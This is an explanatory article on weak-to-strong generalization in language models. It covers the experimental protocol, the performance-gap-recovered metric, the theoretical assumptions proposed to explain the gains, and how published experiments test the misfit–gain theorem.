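# Testing the assumptions of weak-to-strong generalization theory in language model experiments

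## What is a weak-to-strong experiment, and what do the theories assume?

A weak-to-strong experiment measures what a capable language model learns from labels that a less capable model produced. Researchers train the capable model on those labels, errors included, and then score it against the true answers. It is often more accurate than the model that supplied the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and the effect is now known by the paper's title.

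Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies used to steer their models, works when human raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. A future superhuman model might write a million lines of code that no rater could check. Burns and colleagues wanted to study this problem but had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they built an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman system.

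Theorists have since proposed several explanations of the effect. Awano and Suzuki (2026) observe in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that most of the proofs concern abstract classes of functions, linear models or very simple networks. Each proof makes assumptions about the data, the student or the training, and only measurement can show whether language models satisfy them.

### The protocol

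A pretrained language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the model's weights for one task. Burns and colleagues turned 22 public language datasets into two-way classification problems. For instance, they split a multiple-choice science question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer that the model had to classify as right or wrong. They balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%, and replaced the model's last layer with a small linear one that outputs a score for each class.

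1. The experimenters split the dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor predicts the answers for the second half, whose true labels it has never seen. Its predictions are the weak labels.
3. The experimenters fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the second half, using the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
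4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.
5. They score all three models on a separate test set, against true labels.

The split in step 1 matters because a model makes fewer errors on examples whose answers it has trained on. Weak labels for the first half would therefore make the supervisor look more accurate than it is on new examples. Burns and colleagues also kept items that share a question in the same half, which stops answers from leaking between the halves.

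The student's weights are fitted without true labels. However, Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked student scores against true labels many times while developing their methods, so the labels did influence the research indirectly. They held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks from these checks.

Some details of the training procedure vary by task, and several theories depend on these details. For the language tasks, the supervisor provided soft labels, which are probabilities such as "70% right, 30% wrong". The student went through the data twice, with early stopping based on its accuracy on held-out weak labels. For chess puzzles, the supervisor provided only its most likely move, and the student went through 50,000 puzzles five times without early stopping.

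*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, still uses the basic design, but at a much smaller scale. The supervisor is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (about half a billion parameters) and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base (about four billion). The paper again gives the two models separate training data and scores the student on a scale between the same two reference points.

### Gain, in accuracy and in loss

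The gain is the student's improvement over its supervisor on true labels. Suppose the supervisor classifies 70% of the test items correctly, the student 76% and the ceiling model 85%. The gain in accuracy is 6 percentage points. How impressive that is depends on how much there was to win, so Burns and colleagues divide it by the distance between supervisor and ceiling and call the result the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

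PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) = (76 − 70) / (85 − 70) = 6/15 = 0.4

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on true labels. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow, small changes in student accuracy cause large changes in PGR. For example, with a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling of 72%, one percentage point of student accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

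Accuracy records only which class received the higher probability. Training instead minimizes a loss, which for classification is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over examples. A model that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.105, and one that gives it 0.6 incurs 0.511, yet both predictions count as correct. A student can therefore improve in loss without gaining any accuracy. Much of the theory concerns loss, while most experimenters report accuracy, so a proof that the loss must fall implies nothing definite about the 6 points of accuracy in the example. PGR also comes in two versions, because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of loss.

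Soft labels add a complication. If the supervisor gives a class 0.7 and the student gives it exactly 0.7 too, the cross-entropy between them is still 0.611, because the label itself is uncertain. Subtracting this unavoidable part, the entropy of the label, leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero exactly when the two sets of probabilities match. For two classes, with p the first probability and q the second, it is

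KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence between a label and the student's prediction depends on which comes first. For a label of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.9, it is 0.154 with the label first and 0.116 with the prediction first. Ordinary training minimizes the version with the label first. The classification theorem in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) requires the opposite order, so the standard recipe of Burns and colleagues does not meet its conditions without modification.

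### Why any gain is puzzling

The student is trained to match the weak labels. If it matched its supervisor perfectly on new items as well as on the training items, it would score 70% in the example, for a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome if a student could fit unlimited weak labels. To score 76% on a test of 100 items, the student has to correct six more of its supervisor's answers than it spoils, and the weak labels don't indicate which answers are wrong.

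The weak supervisor is a trained model, so its mistakes depend on its inputs. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) stresses that no outside noise process corrupts the labels. The supervisor gets certain inputs wrong, and a sufficiently flexible student could learn that pattern of errors. If the mistakes were random, the student could average them out over many examples, and a gain over the supervisor would not be very surprising.

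Burns and colleagues' informal explanation is that pretraining has already given the large model good representations of many tasks, so it needs the weak labels only to identify which task to perform, not to learn the task from scratch.

An example from Lang and colleagues shows how much depends on the student. The supervisor consists of two crude rules: a review containing "incredible" is positive, and a review containing "horrible" is negative. A classifier that sees only which words occur can put all its weight on those two words, in which case it reproduces every weak label, including the wrong ones, and is no more accurate than the rules. When Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on sentence representations from a pretrained network, it was more accurate than the rules. Both students learned from the same labels, so the gain must have come from the representation and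 from what the classifier could or could not easily fit.

### Four assumptions

The existing theories disagree about what keeps the student from copying its teacher's errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) describe the core mechanism in a way that covers several of these theories: the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The assumptions below differ on what causes this filtering.

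Lang and colleagues assume that the data has a property called expansion, meaning that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. A neighbour might be a paraphrase or a text with a similar representation. If the student mostly gives neighbours the same label, copying one of the supervisor's errors makes it mislabel many of the neighbours too, which worsens its fit to the weak labels.

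Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead make two assumptions about the set of functions that the student can learn. The first is realizability, which means that the set contains the true target. The second is convexity, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Under these assumptions, a student that fits the weak labels as closely as the set allows has a lower true loss than its supervisor. The difference is at least the misfit, which is the student's remaining loss against the weak labels after training. They prove this for squared loss, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the relation to cross-entropy.

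Many analyses also assume that the concept is linearly available. A model turns each input into a long list of internal numbers, its representation, and a concept is linearly available if a weighted sum of those numbers comes close to the right answer. Theorists then treat the representation as frozen, meaning that training fits only the weights of the sum. A linear probe is a classifier trained this way. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defends the simplification, arguing that practitioners often train linear classifiers on fixed representations, and that fine-tuning changes a large language model so little that a linear model built from its gradients describes the process well. Awano and Suzuki question it, pointing out that Burns and colleagues got better performance from full fine-tuning, which changes the representation, than from linear probes. A theory with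 a frozen representation cannot explain that difference.

The remaining assumption, limited fitting, is that the student could copy its supervisor's errors but something in the training run prevents it from fully doing so. Medvedev and colleagues study two-layer networks in which only the top layer learns, and their result depends on early stopping. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in the same kind of network, a student trained without early stopping ends up with exactly its teacher's error. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves for linear regression that a shortage of weak labels can also limit fitting, even when training runs to completion. The gain appears at an intermediate number of labels, because too few give the student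 too little signal and too many pass on the teacher's noise.

Misfit and limited fitting are easy to confuse in an experiment because either could explain why a single trained student has some loss left against its weak labels. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student fits the weak labels as well as its function class allows, so any remaining misfit comes from the class. Under limited fitting, the misfit remains because training ended too soon, and longer training or more labels would shrink it. An experimenter has to vary the length of training or the number of labels to tell the two apart.

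### Three questions for every test

All four assumptions lead to the prediction that the student can beat its supervisor, so a student that scores 76% is weak evidence for any one of them. The value of a test depends on three further questions.

Researchers often report a gain without measuring whether the assumption behind it holds. Li and Cai construct two situations for linear students in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical, and only the hidden true answers differ. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in the first situation and 3 lower in the second. If the experimenter assumes realizability, the visible quantities are enough to determine the gain. The assumption therefore replaces information that would otherwise have to come from true labels, and if it is false, the predicted gain may be wrong too.

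Whether an experiment confirms a predicted gain depends on what the theory predicted. A rise in accuracy does not confirm a prediction about loss, and a theory that predicts the size of the gain is harder to confirm than one that predicts only that there will be one.

An experiment cannot refute a valid theorem, but it can refute the claim that the theorem's assumptions describe language models. Most of these theorems state conditions that are sufficient for the student to improve. If the student improves when those conditions fail, the theorem is still valid but does not explain the improvement. An informative experiment therefore needs a possible outcome that would count against the explanation, preferably one the experimenter named in advance.

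| Assumption | What an experimenter would have to measure | Outcome that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | How many rightly labelled neighbours the wrongly labelled examples have, and how consistently the student treats neighbours | Both quantities are high, and the student still copies the errors |
| Realizability with a misfit–gain relation | How close the student's function class comes to the true labels, and the misfit after training | The class fits the truth well, and the true loss falls by clearly less than the misfit |
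| Linear availability | Accuracy of a linear probe trained on true labels | Probes do poorly on a task where fine-tuned students gain a great deal |
| Limited fitting | Accuracy on true labels as training lengthens or weak labels multiply | The student matches its supervisor ever more closely on the weak labels, and its gain does not shrink |

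## How large are the gains, and how do they vary with model gap and task?

In the first weak-to-strong experiments, students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of models and tasks, but by very different margins. Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. They tested them on language classification, chess puzzles and reward modelling, and the PGR followed a different trend on each.

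### Three kinds of task

On the 22 language datasets, the PGR stayed above 20% even when a very small model supervised a very large one. It rose with both supervisor size and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game so far and must find the best next move. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student. For any given supervisor, the PGR was lower for larger students.

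In the reward modeling task, a model predicts which of two chatbot responses a human rater would prefer. Companies use these predictions to train chatbots. This task is the closest of the three to the practical problem of supervising advanced AI, and it had the worst results. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two models were similar in size.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Trend as the student grows | Effect of adding intermediate models |
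|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more for small gaps | Falls | Substantial improvement, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant | None |

PGR can fall even when the gain in accuracy does not. If a supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles and a mid-sized student with a ceiling of 45% solves 30%, the PGR is 10/25, or 0.4. A larger student that also solves 30% but has a ceiling of 70% has a PGR of only 0.2, although the gain is still 10 points. The real chess results were somewhat like this invented example, since the students' accuracy levelled off as they grew while the ceiling kept rising.

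Chess students also trained for longer than language students, and without early stopping. Longer training gives a large student more time to learn its supervisor's errors, so the downward trend on chess may come partly from the training procedure.

Burns and colleagues left the poor results on reward modelling as an open question, but they found that the labels were only partly responsible. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses the raters preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point where the student did best on the true labels, which a real user could not do, the PGR reached 30–40%.

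More recent work on chat preferences supports the view that low PGRs depend heavily on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97 with the same two models, so the student must have been capable of far more than the existing methods achieved. However, the agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring against the true test labels, which lets a method adapt to that test. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, and one of them failed on code. They also applied one of the top methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

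### Crossing the gap in smaller steps

Chess students did well across small gaps and badly across large ones, so Burns and colleagues split a large gap into several small ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one. Each chain had two intermediate models before the final student and used 50,000 new puzzles at every step. The final students recovered more of the gap than students trained directly on the smallest model's labels, and their accuracy kept rising with their size.

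Chains helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. That makes sense if they help only where the PGR falls as the gap between the weak and strong models grows, which happened only in chess. But this explanation is based on just three tasks, and Burns and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results.

In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) had each student write its own solutions to mathematics problems while a smaller teacher scored every token. At its best point in training, every student beat its teacher. But in contrast to the chess result, every chain through intermediate sizes ended up below direct transfer from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate. Of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one also produced the better student. A theory that describes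 the supervisor only by its error rate therefore can't fully predict how much the student will learn.

### Replications with open-weight models

Outside researchers cannot repeat the GPT-4 experiments exactly, but they can run the same protocol on openly available models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, most of them from the original study. It excluded four datasets on which all three models were almost perfect. The PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets but varied widely among them.

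Unlike the original study, EleutherAI's replication included the confidence loss in its standard recipe and measured performance by ROC AUC instead of accuracy, and both differences affect the numbers. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A student can rank examples better without classifying more of them correctly, so a positive PGR in AUC does not guarantee a gain in accuracy.

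*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports accuracy for 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. The supervisors had one to three billion parameters and the students seven to nine billion. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The students therefore gained 3.3 points over their supervisors, and the PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46. These students were also trained with the confidence loss, so this PGR is not directly comparable with results from ordinary training.

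The upward trend with student size also appears in newer models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise students from two families. Averaged over the paper's classification tasks, the PGR rose from 11% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3% for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 17% for one with eight billion. The larger Qwen student recovered almost twice as much of the performance gap as a Llama student of about the same size, so parameter count is evidently a poor measure of how well a student will do.

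### What could the student do before training?

PGR compares the trained student with its supervisor and ignores what the student could do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measured the untrained students too. It averaged accuracy over five sets of multiple-choice questions and, instead of PGR, reported the student's improvement over its untrained score divided by the improvement that training on true labels would have produced. The table shows both ratios for ordinary training on weak labels, with PGR calculated from the paper's accuracies.

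| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student before training | Student after training | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery from untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B → 1.7B | 52.6% | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 0.12 |

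The largest OLMo2 student has a PGR of 0.83, but it was already 30 points more accurate than its supervisor before training on weak labels, which added less than one point. The gaps between students and supervisors are unusually wide here because the supervisors, unlike those in the original protocol, were not fine-tuned on true labels. But even in the original study, some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. Such a student can have a positive PGR even though the training harmed it.

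Another useful comparison is with a strong model trained directly on the available true labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines the outperforming ratio to measure this. If the ratio is below 1, fine-tuning the strong model on the few true labels would take less compute and give higher accuracy than using them to create a weak supervisor.

### Small gaps make PGR unstable

When only two points separate the supervisor from the ceiling, as in the earlier example, one point of noise in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. Noise of this size is normal, because an accuracy of 81% on a test of 1,500 questions has a standard error of about one point.

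Errors in the other two scores matter as well. Writing w, s and c for the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, small errors change the ratio by approximately

ΔPGR ≈ [Δs − (1 − PGR) Δw − PGR Δc] / (c − w)

All three errors are divided by the same gap. Scoring the models on the same questions cancels some of the error, but a small gap still magnifies the rest.

PGR is much steadier when the gap between the models is wide. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a pair of models about 21 points apart, so a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the student's accuracy became only 0.042 in PGR. Jeon and colleagues had a gap of just 1.6 points for one pair on Amazon reviews. One of the methods they tested left the student 3.5 points below its supervisor, which gave a PGR of −218%. The loss was consistent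 across three runs, so it was not noise, but dividing it by such a small gap makes a modest loss look very large.

A few such values can dominate an average. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60, 70 and 80 on one task, and 80, 77 and 82 on another. The PGRs are 0.5 and −1.5, which average −0.5, although the students beat their supervisors by 3.5 points on average. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) recommends averaging the scores before computing the ratio, which gives 0.32 here. Burns and colleagues reported medians across their language tasks, which also limits the influence of extreme values.

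PGR and the gain in accuracy can support opposite conclusions when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling differs between conditions. Jeon and colleagues studied what happens when the supervisor has trained on a different kind of data from the data it labels. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on reviews by some Amazon customers and had it label other customers' reviews for Qwen2.5-7B. The PGR was 0.53 without this shift and 0.30 with it, which suggests that the shift was harmful. But the gain in accuracy was larger with the shift, at 1.35 points instead of 0.90. The PGR was lower because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was 4.4 points with the shift and 1.7 without it. The student also had more training examples in the shifted condition, so neither measure isolates the effect of the shift.

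Their clearest failures were in image recognition, where the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption. In their text classification experiments, ordinary training on weak labels produced at least a small gain for every student-supervisor pair, with or without a distribution shift.

### The effect of pretraining

Comparing models of different sizes changes many things at once. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the student's size fixed and varied only its amount of pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from the beginning to the end of pretraining. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families, and the tasks were to predict which responses raters found more helpful or more harmless.

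The earliest versions of the students failed to beat their supervisors. Accuracy climbed as pretraining continued, then levelled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar in both model families and on both tasks. The experiment tested the claim that language models need pretraining for weak-to-strong gains, because students beating their supervisors from the start would have counted against it.

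It was a much weaker test of the theory that Yao and colleagues propose as an explanation. The theory represents the student as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the truth as another direction. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the truth, and training then makes no progress even with true labels. Pretraining supplies a better start. If the angle between the starting direction and the truth is small enough, the student's expected squared distance from the truth after training is at most approximately a weighted average of two terms:

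2 − 2τ  and  7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here τ is the cosine of the largest permitted starting angle, δ sets the size of the training steps, G bounds the noise in those steps, μ describes how strongly the loss pulls the student towards the truth, and φ is the bias that the weak labels introduce. As training continues, weight moves from the first term to the second.

Yao and colleagues connect the plateau in their experiments to the second term, because that term depends on the supervisor's bias. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the student's error, so it does not imply that students must stop improving there. A simpler explanation for the failure of the early versions is that their representations probably contained too little information about the task, in which case true labels would not have helped much either. The obstacle in the theory is a bad starting point, but in the language model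 experiments the pretrained model stayed frozen and only a linear layer on top of it was trained on the task. Standard methods for fitting a linear classifier cannot get stuck because of a bad starting point.

### Which way should the gain move?

The gap between two models can grow because the student gets larger or because the supervisor gets smaller. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a larger student raised the PGR and a smaller supervisor lowered it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports the same pattern for preference training. A theory that predicts the gain from the size of the gap alone therefore cannot be right for these tasks.

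The misfit theory of Charikar and colleagues does not firmly predict how student size affects the gain. A larger student is more likely to be able to represent the truth, as the theory requires, but it may also fit the weak labels more closely, which would reduce the misfit and therefore the guaranteed gain. Only measuring the misfit can show which effect is stronger. The theory also concerns the gain in loss, whereas the falling trend on chess is in PGR, which depends on the ceiling too.

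*Discrepancies are Virtue* argues that differences between the supervisor and the student help. The language results fit this view, and Goel and colleagues found that students improved more on tasks where they resembled their supervisors less. The chess results are harder to reconcile with it, because larger students also agreed less with their supervisors but their PGR fell.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves, for a simple kind of network, that a student can have a better scaling law than its teacher only if the teacher is in a certain sense "richer" than the student. A scaling law describes how quickly error falls as data and model size increase. A student can be more accurate than its teacher at one scale without improving at a faster rate, so gains measured at a single scale do not test this theorem, even though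 nearly all of the experiments appear at first to contradict it.

Predictions about loss may not hold for accuracy. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studies models that learn from a teacher during pretraining. Smaller teachers generally improved their students' accuracy on later tasks, but all of them worsened an eight-billion-parameter student's perplexity, a measure based on loss, on text like its training data.

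Zeinalpour and Najafi predict that a student can beat a teacher of equal capacity if it has the right number of weak labels. The evidence from models of equal size is mixed. EleutherAI used trained students to relabel their training data, then trained fresh copies on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Qwen3-0.6B did rise from 52.6% to 59.2% after Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on its own answers, but it may only have learned the format of the questions. When Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more capacity than its teacher, the gain depends on both the student's capacity and the number of labels. Testing this on language models would require varying the two together, but the size comparisons above vary the models and keep the number of labels fixed.

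## Does the loss fall by as much as the student's misfit?

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues gives a lower limit on how much the student's loss will fall, and experimenters can compare this limit with the actual fall.

Let g be the true target, w the supervisor's predictions and s the trained student's predictions, and let E stand for an average over all inputs. The theorem is

E(s − g)² ≤ E(w − g)² − E(s − w)²

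The last term is the misfit. Besides convexity and realizability, the theorem requires s to be the function in the student's set that is closest to w on average over all inputs, including those outside the training sample. The supervisor can be any function.

Convexity is easy to satisfy. If training changes only a linear layer on top of a frozen representation, the student can learn only linear functions of that representation, and an average of two such functions is also linear. Realizability is a much stronger assumption, because it requires some weighted sum of the frozen features to give the right answer on every input.

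### Why the gain should match the misfit

Adding and subtracting s inside the supervisor's error splits it into three parts:

E(w − g)² = E(s − g)² + E(s − w)² + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)]

The theorem follows if the last part is never negative. Suppose it were negative, and move the student a small fraction t of the way from s towards g. The set is convex and contains both functions, so the new function is also available to the student. Its distance from the weak labels is

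E(s − w)² + 2t E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t² E(g − s)²

For a small enough t, the negative middle term outweighs the last one, so the new function fits the weak labels better than s does. This contradicts s being the best fit, so the last part cannot be negative. Geometrically, training projects the supervisor's predictions onto the student's set, and if the truth lies in that set, the projection moves them closer to the truth.

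For linear students the prediction is exact. They can step away from g as easily as towards it, so the same argument also rules out a positive value for the last part. That part is therefore zero, and the gain equals the misfit.

A small example shows how the theorem works and how it fails. Two inputs are equally likely, and the student must give both the same value. The weak labels are 0 and 1.4. The closest single value is their mean, 0.7, so the misfit is 0.7² = 0.49.

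| True values | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain in loss | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.18 | 1.09 | −0.91 | 0.49 |

If the true values are 1 and 1, which a constant can represent, the gain equals the misfit. If they are 0 and 2, which no constant can represent, the student does much worse than its supervisor. As in Li and Cai's pair of situations, only the true values differ. The student discards the difference between the two weak labels in both cases, but that difference was an error in the first and useful information in the second.

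For any linear student, the algebra gives a general version of this. Let g₀ be the best approximation to the truth that the student could learn. Then

gain = misfit − 2E[(g − g₀)(w − s)]

Here w − s is the part of the weak labels that the student discards, and g − g₀ is the part of the truth that it cannot represent. The gain falls short of the misfit when these two parts resemble each other. If ε is the average of (g − g₀)², the correction can be as large as 2√(ε × misfit), so the student is certain to improve only if the misfit is more than four times ε. In the second row of the table, ε is 1, so the misfit would have to exceed 4 to guarantee an improvement, but it is only 0.49.

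Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for targets that the student can only approximate and for a finite number n of weak labels. This version adds error terms to the right-hand side, one proportional to √ε and others that shrink like n^(−1/4). These terms shrink slowly, since halving the terms that depend on n takes sixteen times as many labels, and reducing ε a hundredfold reduces its term only tenfold. The theorem leaves their constants unspecified, so a single result in which the loss falls by less than the misfit can't contradict it. Experiments can still measure how large the shortfall is in practice.

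### Tests on molecules, essays and reviews

Charikar and colleagues found gains almost equal to the misfit in synthetic experiments, where they constructed the target. They then tested real regression tasks, in each case freezing the representations and training a linear layer on top.

The molecular tests used MolBERT, a language model pretrained on molecules written as strings of text. The student was the standard 12-layer model, and the supervisors were eight much smaller two-layer versions with very little pretraining. Of the three datasets, ESOL covers solubility in water, Lipop covers how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and FreeSolv covers the energy released or absorbed when a molecule enters water.

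Two further tests used ordinary text. In the first, models predicted the marks that graders gave, on six scales such as grammar and vocabulary, to essays by school pupils learning English. The student was BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, and the supervisors were mostly smaller versions of it. In the second, models predicted the score, from 0 to 4, of French reviews of public services. The student was a French model with 335 million parameters, and the supervisors were eight smaller French models.

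Charikar and colleagues conclude from plots of gain against misfit that misfit accurately describes the gain on the molecules and that the text results largely follow the same trend. Their tables for the molecules are less favourable. They list the student's actual error next to the theorem's upper limit on it, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On Lipop, the student's error was above this limit for all eight supervisors, by about 0.04 to 0.17. These deviations are modest, since the errors themselves were between 1.07 and 1.24.

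The deviations on ESOL are much larger. For four of the eight supervisors the limit is negative, which means that the misfit was larger than the supervisor's entire error. The gain could not have matched the misfit in these cases, because a squared error cannot be negative. With the largest supervisor, for example, the limit is −0.89 and the student's error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms are not negligible. On FreeSolv, too, the student's error exceeded the limit for every supervisor, so the gain was smaller than the misfit in all 24 combinations of supervisor and dataset.

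The tables do not show why. Small datasets may be part of the reason, because the theorem concerns the best fit over all inputs and the student saw only a sample. The tables also leave out the error of the same student trained on true labels, which would have given an estimate of ε, so the experiments did not measure the assumption behind the prediction.

Gain and misfit would also be expected to rise together across supervisors of different quality, because a worse supervisor leaves more room for improvement and its labels are usually harder to fit. If the student ended up with about the same error under every supervisor, a plot of gain against misfit would slope upwards even if the projection argument were irrelevant. The size of the gain is a better test than the slope, and on the molecules it did not match the theory's prediction.

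### Choosing among supervisors

Charikar and colleagues derive a practical rule from the theorem for choosing among several supervisors. The rule is to train a student on each supervisor's labels, subtract the student's misfit from the supervisor's error to get a limit on the student's error, and keep the student with the lowest limit. The rule could work even where the limits are wrong, as long as they rank the students correctly.

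The table compares the rule's choice with the best available student and with a simpler policy of always using the largest supervisor.

| Dataset | Misfit minus gain, across supervisors | Student's error, rule's choice | Student's error, largest supervisor | Lowest student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.04 to 0.17 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 1.1 to 3.4 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 0.1 to 6.5 | 5.00 | 4.78 | 3.84 |

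On Lipop and ESOL, the rule picks the best student. On FreeSolv, it picks the fourth best, whose error is 30% higher than the best student's. The FreeSolv results varied a lot between the three ways of splitting the data, so the exact order of the students there means little. Always using the largest supervisor would have done just as well on Lipop and ESOL and slightly better on FreeSolv, so these tests give no evidence that calculating the misfit helps.

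A more basic problem is that the rule uses the supervisor's true error. Estimating that error requires inputs with true labels, and anyone who has those can score the trained students on them directly. The rule would be useful only if the supervisor's error were known from another source.

### From squared loss to cross-entropy

Language model experiments mostly involve classification, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju brought within reach of the theory. They noticed that the projection argument works for a whole family of measures called Bregman divergences, which includes both squared distance and KL divergence. For classification the result is

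CE(g, s) ≤ CE(g, w) − KL(s‖w)

where CE is the average cross-entropy against the truth and the last term is the misfit. The student has to minimize this misfit, in which the order is the reverse of ordinary training.

The set of linear probes for classification is also not convex. Each probe passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and the average of two such curves is generally not another curve of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training k probes, or heads, on the same frozen representation and letting the student predict a weighted average of their probabilities. They prove that this adds an error of order 1/√k for two classes. They still assume realizability and need the heads' probabilities not to be too close to 0 or 1, which they encourage by penalizing large weights.

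They tested this recipe with k = 100 on four of the datasets from the original weak-to-strong study: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (questions that require common sense about a story) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews). The smallest GPT-2 model supervised the medium, large and XL versions. They trained each student from ten random starting points.

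Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four datasets, larger students had more misfit and a lower true loss. The theory alone does not predict whether misfit rises or falls with student size. In the same experiments on images, students with more misfit also had lower losses.

However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. According to the theorem, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error due to the limited number of heads, so the experiments confirmed the direction of the relationship but not its size. The misfit also exceeded the gain in the earlier molecular tests, which used a different loss and different models.

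### Finding the assumption that failed

The shortfall could come from too few heads, from training that did not find the best fit, or from a truth that the student cannot represent. Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the number of heads by training the largest student with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. Adding heads brought misfit and gain closer together on all four language datasets, as the theory predicts. Beyond a certain number, though, extra heads made little difference, and a gap remained at 100, so lack of convexity explains only part of the shortfall.

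Imperfect training is harder to rule out. The reversed objective with many heads is not convex in the weights, so an optimizer can miss the best fit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju mention this difficulty and their choice to train only the heads as possible reasons why their accuracies were lower than in the original study.

They consider the failure of realizability a major cause. As evidence, they trained the strong models on true labels and found that a substantial test loss remained. This is a direct attempt to test the assumption, but the ceiling model's loss combines error from the limits of the student's features, error that no model could avoid, and error from having too little training data.

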